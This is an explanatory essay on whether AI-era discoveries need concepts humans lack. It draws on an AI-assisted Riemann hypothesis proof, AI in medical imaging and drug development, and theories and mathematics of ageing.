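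Attempts to explain the proof help show where such a concept could be. Rubinstein's draft 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It traces that inequality back to thirteen simpler statements but does not fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves a central estimate about whole numbers unproved. Mathematicians can therefore explain how the hypothesis follows from the estimate, so any unfamiliar concept in the proof is probably in the part that establishes the estimate.

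### What the proof contains

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first is to show that, over very long stretches of numbers, a certain weighted sum over primes never rises much above the square root of x.

The second step uses the ceiling to rule out zeros with a real part greater than 1/2. Such a zero would add a wave that grew faster than the square root, and since a wave goes up as well as down, it would eventually break through the ceiling. The third step uses a symmetry that Riemann already knew. Any zeros off the line where the real part is 1/2 come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

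The hard part is proving the upper limit. Alpöge traces the method to Sergei Stepanov, who in the late 1960s studied an easier, related problem, counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov built a polynomial that was zero several times over at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times at each of N solutions, then N × m is at most D, so there are at most D/m solutions. For a given D, more repeats therefore give a lower limit.

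Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The proof gets a similar effect from theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. It links about √x of them in a chain, and Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that length. According to *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, by the AI company Axiom Math (2026), the proof then uses theta lifts to build a determinant, a single number calculated from a square table, and bounds its size from above and below. The largest terms in the two bounds are the same, and what remains after they cancel is the ceiling on the primes.

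Theta lifts are decades old, but nobody had used them like this. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression, given in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Zador, who is not a mathematician, reports that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell.

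That last judgement could change. Buzzard told a reporter in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Without knowing why, mathematicians can't be sure they have recognised every concept in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also expect mathematicians to explain the proof's "new ideas".

The difference between a new idea and a new concept can be slight. Using a chain of theta lifts in place of a repeated zero is, for now, an unusual combination of known mathematics. It may become a concept if mathematicians name it and use it elsewhere. This may already be starting, since Axiom Math extended the method to a wider class of functions within nine days. The page for that result is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". Even so, nothing suggests the idea is beyond human grasp, since number theorists already know the pieces.

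People may have lacked the breadth to find this proof. Alpöge admits he has little mastery of one of the areas the proof depends on, and few people could be expert in all of them. This fits the evidence that human minds are limited in how much they can bring together at once. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through more moves than any person could. The comparison leaves out the months Alpöge spent guiding the work. He chose the problem and two of the main ideas to combine, then found that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. So the proof does not show what Claude would have found alone.

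### Hard to find and easy to check

Some discoveries are easy to check without a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding, subtracting and multiplying. For example, one rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and the rule that turns (x, y) into (x − y², y) undoes it. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture is that any rule whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone by a rule of the same kind.

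By July 2026 a counterexample found with Fable, another of Anthropic's models, had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false for three or more variables. A student could verify it by checking that the determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output. No rule can then recover the input from that output, because either input could have produced it. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the check is extremely quick but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example.

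The counterexample is a particular formula, not a concept. A good idea may have guided the search for it, but people can confirm that the formula works without learning that idea. They can also look for the idea by studying why the formula works, which is easier than searching thousands of pages.

### Is a checked proof enough?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that "proof" has two meanings. A logical proof is a valid chain of steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, share and build on. For most of history, logical proofs were also intelligible, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding it. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede call such a proof an answer rather than a solution, and compare it to 42, the computer's answer to life,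 the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, a follow-up written after the Riemann proof, points out that a proof is special because, in principle, anyone can go through it without trusting anyone else. A mathematician who accepts 17 million unread lines has to trust the programs that checked them.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had made a related complaint in September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

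Tao sees understanding as work that can follow the proof. On the day of the Riemann announcement, he ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put Riemann last, behind two results on fluid flow that, unlike it, came with papers. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a lecture in which Tao asked mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digestion. He said the most valuable stage of digestion is when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

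Others put more weight on certainty. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available, although he too expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Certainty is also useful by itself. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis is true. All of these results now hold, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

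A readable proof can also be unreliable. On the day Alpöge announced the Lean proof, a Stanford mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, the mathematician added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it. Even when a result has both a readable proof and a checked one, the two may not match. Torres describes a study of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Someone who studied the paper would be learning an argument that Lean had not checked.

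"Empty" is too strong a word for a theorem that settles so many others, but De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing. People can learn from a checked proof that a theorem is true without gaining any new concepts, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn new concepts from AI. Mathematicians are trying to learn more than that from this proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

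### What 160 years of failure meant

Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and for much of that time they lacked some essential concept. Nobody in 1859 had theta lifts or most of the other tools in the proof. People developed them later, often for other purposes, and by 2026 mathematicians still needed a way to combine them.

A mathematician who is stuck can't easily tell which of those two situations they are in. When Maynard could see no way to begin, the necessary concepts were probably already in the literature, but a number theorist a century earlier would have felt just as stuck. This is another reason to doubt arguments like McGinn's, in which long bafflement counts as a sign that the human mind cannot form the right concept.

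Conversely, a problem may not need the concepts people first used to solve it. In the 1940s, André Weil rebuilt the foundations of a branch of geometry partly to prove the result about counting solutions. Stepanov later proved many of the same cases with little more than polynomials. Similarly, a future proof that solves another famous problem might introduce a new concept, and a simpler proof might later do without it.

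The AI proofs are also a biased sample, because they cover only problems that machines managed to solve. Problems that need a concept nobody has are more likely to be among those still open, and we cannot estimate how many such problems there are from the successes of 2026.

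## Is the cure of disease held up by missing concepts?

Missing concepts probably hold up the cure of some diseases, but nobody can say for certain which ones. For many other diseases, researchers can name a different obstacle. Mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as soon as programs had checked it, but finding out whether a drug works in people takes years, however good the idea behind it.

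### What can block a cure

Scientists understood the cause of sickle cell disease decades before they could treat it by editing genes. In 1949 the chemist Linus Pauling and his colleagues traced the disease to abnormal haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. By the late 1950s Vernon Ingram had found the one faulty building block in the protein. In 2023 regulators first approved a treatment that edits patients' genes. For most of the time in between, doctors had no tool for changing genes in living cells.

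The obstacles are now manufacture and access. A laboratory has to edit each patient's cells, and in the United States the treatment costs about $2 million. Even a cheap cure can fail to reach patients. Antibiotics have cured tuberculosis since the mid-twentieth century, but the disease still kills more than a million people a year.

Alzheimer's disease is harder to classify. Researchers have known for decades that the protein beta-amyloid builds up in patients' brains, but drugs that clear it slow the decline only a little. Scientists may have the wrong concept of the disease, or they may have roughly the right one but lack good data from living brains or treat patients too late. Experiments to decide between these possibilities are slow, because the disease develops over decades and mice do not get it naturally.

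### Stomach ulcers and metformin

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on too much acid, often brought on by stress. From the late 1970s they could prescribe drugs that greatly reduced the acid. The ulcers healed, but most came back when patients stopped taking the drugs.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. Most experts thought bacteria could not live in stomach acid, and a large American study in 1954 had looked for them and found none. Warren and a younger doctor, Barry Marshall, grew the microbe in 1982. Two years later Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach. Trials then showed that a short course of antibiotics stopped most ulcers linked to the bacterium from returning.

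The new concept of an ulcer as an infection was decisive in that it let doctors look for an antibiotic to cure it, which nobody who blamed acid had reason to do. But Warren and Marshall formed it by applying the century-old concept of a pathogen to an organ that others had ruled out. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, had been giving ulcer patients antibiotics since 1958 but had convinced few colleagues. Humans could easily form the idea, but a false belief about the stomach delayed it.

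Metformin, the most widely used drug for type 2 diabetes, had the opposite history. It descends from a herbal remedy, goat's rue, and the French doctor Jean Sterne reported in 1957 that it lowered patients' blood sugar. Researchers later learned that it makes the liver release less sugar, but they still disagree about how. Doctors have treated many millions of people with it anyway. It controls diabetes rather than curing it, and the poor understanding of this family of drugs has harmed patients. Phenformin, a close relative, sometimes caused a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, and several countries withdrew it in the 1970s.

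A machine could therefore help patients without giving anyone a new concept. Shaywitz (2026), who has worked on drug development at Merck, similarly argues in *AI in Drug R&D* that human genetics, a well-tested biomarker (a measurable sign of disease) or a pattern found by AI may predict what will help patients before anyone can explain why.

### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They cannot tell from the photograph whether the patient is a man or a woman, though they have little reason to try, since they usually know already. Researchers at Google trained a neural network that can tell, using about 1.8 million photographs. It scored 0.97 on a measure called AUC, which means that if it compared a random man's retina with a random woman's, it would correctly pick out the man's 97% of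 the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out what such a network uses. They trained one on only a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes. Then they made heat maps of the regions that most affected its answers, and used the network to alter photographs so that it would classify them as more strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained tube-like structures that resembled blood vessels, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, became more distinct.

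The researchers treated these pictures as a source of guesses rather than an explanation. They wrote down 14, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches. Nine of the guesses held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. On average, men's vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men. The differences are small. Men averaged 351 branches and women 335, but the typical spread within each sex was about 60.

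To see whether people could learn the cue, the team showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one from each sex, and asked them to pick the man's. They got 51.6% right, about what guessing would give. After a lesson of about 15 minutes, including practice with feedback, they got 65.9% right. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did just as well. Judging by its scores on two sets of test images, the team's own network would get 66% and 73% of such pairs right, so the lesson took people most of the way from guessing to the network's accuracy.

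The ophthalmologists beat the 50% expected from guessing by only about a third as much as the Google network did, so they had not learned most of what it could detect. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind such predictions as elusive. The Google network learned from several hundred times as many photographs as the ophthalmologists did. It may use a few more cues that someone could point out, or hundreds of faint ones that nobody could keep track of.

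The cues people did learn are new facts about the retina, but they required no new concept. Any ophthalmologist could have counted the branches, but nobody had a reason to. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks, which professionals took years to master. Once researchers identified the feature to look for and explained it, beginners soon did as well as the professionals.

### Race in X-rays

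*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally consider impossible. The networks had AUC scores between 0.91 and 0.99 on images from hospitals not used in training. The study treated race as a social and legal category, which makes it even less obvious what the networks could be detecting.

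Gichoya and colleagues tested the explanations they could think of but could not find a specific feature that explained the results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Removing the information about bone density made little difference, and in most cases a ninth of the image was enough for nearly the full score. Some networks succeeded even on images so heavily filtered that a person could no longer see any anatomy.

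Later work suggests that part of the cue comes from how hospitals take X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) summarise this research in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. One team predicted race using only the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their locations. Another found that the patient's position relative to the machine contributed a lot. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) points out that position can depend on how ill or mobile the patient is, and on social factors missing from the records. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a method for describing in words how two sets of X-rays differ, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological causes.

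That explanation may be incomplete. Gichoya and colleagues found that the networks still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. The 2024 work also reports a possible cue in the image itself, which is how clearly the skeleton stands out from the soft tissue. Nobody has isolated a cue that would let doctors match the networks, and Sutariya and Petersen still describe race as imperceptible to radiologists.

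Someone who did learn the cue might learn nothing about medicine. If a network uses signs of where and how a hospital took the X-ray, it could give accurate answers without finding any new biology. For anyone hoping to discover concepts by studying an accurate network, this is a more serious problem than the difficulty of reading its features. The network could also harm patients, because if it can detect race, race might influence its diagnoses.

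### Reading new biology out of models

Sex and race are convenient for research because patients' records already list them. Finding an unknown sign of disease is harder. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reviews networks that look for anything unusual in retinal images without having learned a list of signs. Studies so far show that these networks can find signs doctors already know. They do best with sharp, high-contrast abnormalities and poorly with faint ones, which doctors are more likely to have missed. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) takes a more targeted approach, using a network that predicts sex to look for differences in how diabetic eye disease appears in men and women.

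Researchers have found something similar in models trained on DNA. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from all the main branches of life. Researchers examined it with sparse autoencoders and found features that matched things biologists had already named, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene. Evo 2 had learned these concepts without anyone labelling them. But researchers identify such features by comparing them with known biology, so this method favours familiar concepts. If Evo 2 contains a concept biologists lack, it is probably among the features nobody has named.

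The closest AI has come to finding new biology with a direct medical use is in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to propose blocking a protein called TNIK and design a molecule to do so. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, one of the lead investigators of the drug's trial says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. If the drug works, AI will have found an important fact about the disease, but one that can be stated in familiar concepts such as "protein", "inhibitor" and "fibrosis".

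### AI-designed drugs at the end of 2026

Regulators require companies to test a drug in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to about 3,000 patients. AIAIAI.FYI found no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, but several have reached the late stages of testing.

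| Drug | Condition | What AI did | Stage in November 2026 | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped choose among more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo |
| Rentosertib | Pulmonary fibrosis | Proposed the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, results due about October 2029 | In Phase 2, lung capacity rose 98 mL on the top dose and fell 20 mL on placebo |
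| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase 3, results due in late 2028 or early 2029 | No Phase 3 results yet |

Zasocitinib could be the first to win approval. The FDA's decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Zasocitinib blocks the protein TYK2, as does Sotyktu, which is already on the market. It beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison, Gardner reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). Researchers already knew that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, so the computers' contribution was a better molecule. How much credit AI deserves for that molecule is also disputed. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term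 I would use".

Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can find new biology. The Phase 2 results are encouraging because people with this disease normally lose lung capacity, but the trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. The Phase 3 trial will treat about 320 patients for a year.

Other candidates have done worse. A Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026). Recursion, another AI company, found that a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels was safe but found little evidence that it worked, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025).

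Bilodeau reports that AI drugs do better than others in Phase 1, but that the advantage may not last. This would fit if AI improves the design of the molecule more than the hypothesis about what causes the disease. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe, but in Phase 2 it also has to act on something that drives the disease. The website Live in the Future cites a 2026 review that gives AI drugs an 8–12% chance of approval, about the same as other drugs. No AI drug has been approved yet, so that figure can only be a projection.

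The record also provides little evidence about the AI systems of late 2026. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and any drug now in Phase 3 came from a much weaker system than those available today. Because trials take so long, evidence about what AI can do for patients will always be several years out of date.

### Faster discovery or better odds

Bilodeau cites estimates that a new drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. David Siderovski, a pharmacologist at the University of North Texas, told Fortune that the process takes about 10 years and is slow on purpose, to make sure drugs are safe and effective.

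Suppose a company spends five years finding a drug and seven on trials and approval, and one in ten drugs entering trials succeeds. These round numbers are within the published ranges. The company puts 100 drugs into trials.

| Change | Years per drug | Approved drugs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 |
| Discovery takes no time | 7 | 10 |
| Half of drugs succeed | 12 | 50 |
| Both | 7 | 50 |

Instant discovery would bring each drug to patients five years sooner, which could save many lives, but the trials would still take seven years and 90 of the 100 drugs would still fail. If a better concept of the disease raised the success rate to five in ten, the company would get 50 drugs instead of 10. With unlimited candidates, it could also get 50 drugs by testing 500, but that would take five times as many trials and expose hundreds of thousands of volunteers to drugs that did not work or were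 not safe.

Even with better odds, the company would need more late-stage trials than before. According to FDA figures quoted by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1 and 33% of those pass Phase 2, so only about 23 of every 100 reach Phase 3. For 50 to win approval, at least 50 would have to go through Phase 3, so the company would complete more than twice as many of these trials, the largest ones, for the same number of drugs started.

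Some of those trials could be smaller, though. A common rule of thumb puts the number of patients needed in each group at

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs about 25. A better concept could therefore speed up trials by leading to drugs with larger effects. Companies would still need enough patients to detect rare side effects, and enough time to see whether the benefit lasts.

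*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), led by Andreas Bender and co-written by Shaywitz, modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate, and found that a higher success rate in trials, especially in Phase 2, made the most difference. Much AI work focuses on finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of data on binding. Databases list more than a million such molecules, but companies sell only a few thousand drugs.

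A new concept is only one way to improve a drug's odds of success. A drug can fail in Phase 2 because researchers misunderstood the disease, because too little of the drug reached the right tissue, or because they designed the trial badly. Better measurements could also improve the success rate without any new concepts.

### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, makes the best-known case that AI could get past these obstacles. He predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that "powerful AI" would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He expects it to help prevent or cure most infectious diseases, most cancers and Alzheimer's.

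He argues that major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them ten times as often. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Scientists could also have made many of them earlier. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

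The CRISPR example depends on hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many odd features of bacteria, and nobody could tell which would prove useful without working on them. Successful scientists also attract money and good students, which helps them succeed again. Amodei acknowledges that his tenfold figure is a guess.

He lists five things that would limit even a very intelligent system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
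- **Need for data.** Cleverness cannot replace measurements that nobody has made.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials, and people's habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. For example, it might develop laboratory tests that replace some animal experiments. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

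Missing concepts play a small part in his argument. Of the seven kinds of major discovery he lists, six are tools or treatments, such as microscopes, genome sequencing and CRISPR. The other is conceptual insights, and his examples are germ theory and the link between the immune system and cancer. If he is right, AI could transform medicine mainly by inventing better tools, without forming any concept that humans couldn't grasp.

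In his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the earlier one as a "dream" of a civilisation that had dealt with the risks of AI. The forecast was always conditional on dealing with those risks and on powerful AI existing.

### What drug developers say

Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, also expects AI to transform health eventually. According to Shaywitz, Koller rejects the assumption that people already know enough biology for a clever AI to find the cures in it. She divides drug discovery into finding what drives a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has made most of its visible progress on the second task, so companies are getting better at making drugs that act on a chosen target, but the target is often not what drives the disease.

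Companies also tend to choose the same targets. In 2024, about a quarter of all drug-target pairings involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of new targets entering development each year had fallen sharply over the previous decade. Part of the reason may be financial. Jack Scannell, who also co-wrote the article, points out that a company can patent a molecule, but a better way of predicting what will work in patients also helps its competitors. If nobody earns much from understanding a disease better, a missing concept that people could find may remain undiscovered.

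Biologists can't always fix the problem by feeding AI more of the data they have. The chemist Derek Lowe wrote of existing collections of cell data, "We don't know how to clean this stuff up." *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes him and the investor Bijan Salehizadeh, who expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork but not with enrolling patients at hundreds of sites. Robert Nelsen, a more hopeful investor, thinks AI will fundamentally disrupt the drug industry once it has more data on cells and populations, though he wants faster regulation too.

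Amodei and Koller are closer than they first seem. Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots and invents new ways to measure things, and he does not expect it to find cures by analysing old data. Koller wants much more measurement of human biology, especially of how cells respond when researchers disturb them, and thinks AI can help build models of particular diseases from the results. They differ mainly over how quickly anyone can get those measurements.

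For slow diseases, a good early marker would help most. If a blood test could show within weeks that a drug was stopping Alzheimer's, researchers could try many drugs in the time one trial takes now. Shaywitz, who worked on such markers at Merck, warns that a marker is useful only if it predicts what later happens to patients. To prove that it does, researchers have to measure the marker and then wait for the disease to run its course, and AI cannot shorten the wait.

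## Would much longer lives need a new idea of what ageing is?

Much longer lives would require medicine to slow or reverse ageing itself, which curing diseases one at a time would not do. Researchers disagree about what ageing is, so they may lack a concept needed to explain it. But a treatment could work before they agree, just as metformin treated diabetes before anyone understood how the drug worked.

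Cures add little to the average lifespan. *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* (2012) estimates that eliminating all cardiovascular disease would add 2.87 years. Someone who survives a heart attack at 80 is still likely, because of their age, to die of cancer, diabetes or Alzheimer's disease within a couple of years.

Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* that eliminating all such diseases would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy, bringing it to just over 90. They sorted 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which each does most harm, and counted as aging-related those whose harm keeps rising with age, including heart disease, type 2 diabetes and dementia.

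Ashwin and colleagues conclude that even this would not produce extreme lifespans, because old people would still die of other causes, such as infections. But their calculation leaves death rates from infections unchanged. A 90-year-old often dies of an infection that a 30-year-old would survive, so a treatment that slowed ageing should prevent some of those deaths. The figure of 17.4 years is therefore an estimate of what cures could do, and slowing ageing might do more.

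### A risk that doubles every eight years

In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz, an actuary for a life insurance company, noticed that an adult's risk of dying rises by about the same percentage with each year of age. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, gives the modern form of the Gompertz law:

μ(x) = α e^(βx)

Here μ(x) is the death rate at age x, α sets the overall level of risk, and β sets how fast the risk grows. The risk doubles every (ln 2)/β years. For American men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (2025) gives α as about 0.000058 and β as about 0.085, which makes the doubling time 8.2 years. At these values, about 1 in 575 men aged 40 dies each year, and about 1 in 19 men aged 80.

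A treatment could change either number. If it halved the risk at every age, a man of 80 would have the risk that a man of 72 has now. This would delay death by about eight years, the time the risk takes to double. Slowing the doubling could add far more years, because the benefit grows with age. The table applies the formula to the same American men.

| Change | Average lifespan if it applies from birth | Average age at death if it starts at 40 |
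|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 80 |
| Risk halved at every age | 87 | 88 |
| Doubling time a quarter longer | 96 | 87 |
| Doubling time twice as long | 142 | 105 |

The figure of 142 comes from applying the formula well past any age at which it has been tested, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast. The last column shows that people already in middle age would gain much less from slower ageing than people who had it from birth.

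Progress so far seems to have come almost entirely from lowering α. Kirkwood describes a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates. Death rates differed greatly, but after age 40 they doubled about every eight years in all these populations. Australians in Japanese prison camps in 1945 died at a much higher rate than civilians at home, but their risk of death rose with age at the same pace. Some later work, however, suggests that conditions early in life affect β.

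Other species show that the time it takes for the risk of death to double can change. It is about 220 days in house mice and 3,100 days in humans, a 14-fold difference between two mammals. In fruit flies, temperature changes how fast the risk rises with age, while diet changes only its level. *Hacking Aging* (2018) argues that no natural law requires the exponential rise, since the risk can stay constant for long periods or even fall with age.

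Nobody knows what sets the doubling time of human death rates. Kirkwood describes one possible explanation, borrowed from engineering, in which the body consists of vital blocks that each contain several interchangeable parts. A block fails only when all its parts have failed, and the body dies if any block fails. Individual parts do not become more likely to fail as they get older, but the body becomes more fragile as it uses up its spares. Gavrilov and Gavrilova showed that death rates in such a system can follow the Gompertz law, at least at first. If bodies work this way, ageing may have no single cause to discover.

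### What 103 researchers think ageing is

*Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people at a 2022 conference on ageing research. About 30% of the 103 people who responded were professors, and no more than half of the respondents gave the same answer to any question.

About 30% of respondents defined ageing as a loss of function over time. The other definitions fell into nine groups, including an accumulation of damage, a rising risk of death and a developmental programme. About 30% said damage causes ageing, and six people said they didn't know the cause. The most common answer to when ageing begins was age 20, chosen by 22%. But nearly half chose a point before birth: 18% chose gastrulation, when the embryo forms its main layers, 16.5% conception, and 13% the formation of eggs and sperm.

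These differences affect which treatments researchers would count as successful. Men's death rates do not rise between 20 and 25, but molecular measures show men getting older during those years. If a drug stopped those molecular changes in young men, the respondents would disagree about whether it had slowed ageing.

The survey is not strong evidence that ageing research resembles medicine before germ theory. Biologists disagree about how to define a species, yet they have learned a great deal about evolution. The respondents also agreed more than their definitions suggest, since most treated ageing as a harmful process that has causes and might be slowed.

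About a third of them named the basic nature of ageing and rejuvenation as the field's most important open question, which is a better sign that something is missing. Gladyshev and colleagues say that little research addresses it directly. *Open problems in ageing science* links 10,808 articles to the question "Why do we age?", but an article can be relevant to that question without testing an answer.

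### Damage, programmes and lost information

According to *Foundations of Gerophysics* (2026), Gladyshev himself favours damage as the explanation for ageing. He argues that many kinds of molecular damage unavoidably build up in cells, though cells can dilute the damage by dividing. He cites experiments in which organisms lived longer when their food came from younger sources. The results fit his view, but food from young and old sources may also differ in ways other than damage.

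A second account is that ageing continues a developmental programme, because the growth processes that build a young body never fully switch off and cause disease later in life. *The hyperfunction theory* describes how the biologist Mikhail Blagosklonny used this idea to argue against the theory that reactive forms of oxygen cause ageing by damaging molecules. He accepted that damage increases with age, but pointed out that his own knowledge of the theory had also increased as he aged: "Does this knowledge cause my aging? I hope not". In his view, the damage is a symptom of diseases that are already well advanced. Rapamycin, a drug that dampens a growth signal, lengthens the lives of mice, which supports his account.

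David Sinclair, a geneticist at Harvard, thinks ageing is largely a loss of information. *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026) summarises his view that DNA stays mostly intact, but damage and repair gradually degrade the epigenome, the chemical instructions that control which genes each cell uses. A nerve cell, for example, would slowly stop working like a young nerve cell. If Sinclair is right, the cell may still contain what it needs to recover.

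In the best-known summary of the field, published in 2013, Carlos López-Otín and four colleagues listed nine "hallmarks of ageing" without choosing between such accounts. The hallmarks include DNA damage, the shortening of telomeres (the protective ends of chromosomes) and the exhaustion of stem cells. The same group later extended the list to twelve. Ideally, a hallmark appears with age, speeds up ageing when researchers make it worse, and slows ageing when they relieve it.

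Critics such as the biologists David Gems and João Pedro de Magalhães object that the hallmarks are a list, not a theory. The list doesn't establish which hallmarks cause the others, or why the same changes take about three years in a mouse and eighty in a person. It resembles the lists of predisposing causes in medical textbooks before germ theory, although much better experiments support it. A full theory would let someone calculate a species' doubling time from measurements of its cells, but none of the three accounts makes that possible yet.

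### What does an ageing clock measure?

An ageing clock is a formula that estimates a person's age, or risk of death, from molecular data. Most clocks use DNA methylation, chemical tags that help switch genes on and off. In 2013 the geneticist Steve Horvath trained a program on thousands of samples from people of known age, and it picked out 353 places on the DNA where methylation changes with age. His clock multiplies the amount of methylation at each place by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into years. Its estimates were typically wrong by less than four years.

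Researchers are interested in an ageing clock's errors, because people whose clock age is higher than their real age tend to die sooner. A clock that always matched a patient's real age would give a doctor no more information than the patient's date of birth. Researchers therefore trained later clocks to predict illness or death directly.

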